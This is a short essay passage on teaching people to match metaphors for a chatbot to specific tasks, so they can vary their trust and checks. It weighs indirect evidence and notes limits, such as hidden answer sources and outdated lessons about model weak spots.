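Matching each metaphor to a task would extend Gupta and colleagues' argument for using several. Daniel might think of his chatbot as an editor when it shortens a letter, as a search engine when it cites a page, and as a blurry copy of the web when it answers from memory. Each comparison would lead to a different check. He would reread the shortened letter for changes in meaning, open the cited page, and look up any local or obscure detail in an answer from memory.

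Teaching with metaphors could plausibly help people vary their trust from task to task, but the evidence is indirect. The study of people who were told where an AI tends to fail supports teaching how reliability differs between tasks, but it doesn't show that metaphors are a good way to do so. A list might work as well. The voice assistant that switched between metaphors earned no more trust than an ordinary one, but its roles were matched to the manner that suited each task, not to how reliable the assistant was at it.

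Matching also requires Daniel to know whether an answer came from memory or a search, which the screen doesn't always show. A lesson about weak spots can also go out of date when a company changes the model. A pupil who learned in 2024 that chatbots are bad at maths would now greatly underrate them, but the habit of looking for a source or a proof would still be useful.
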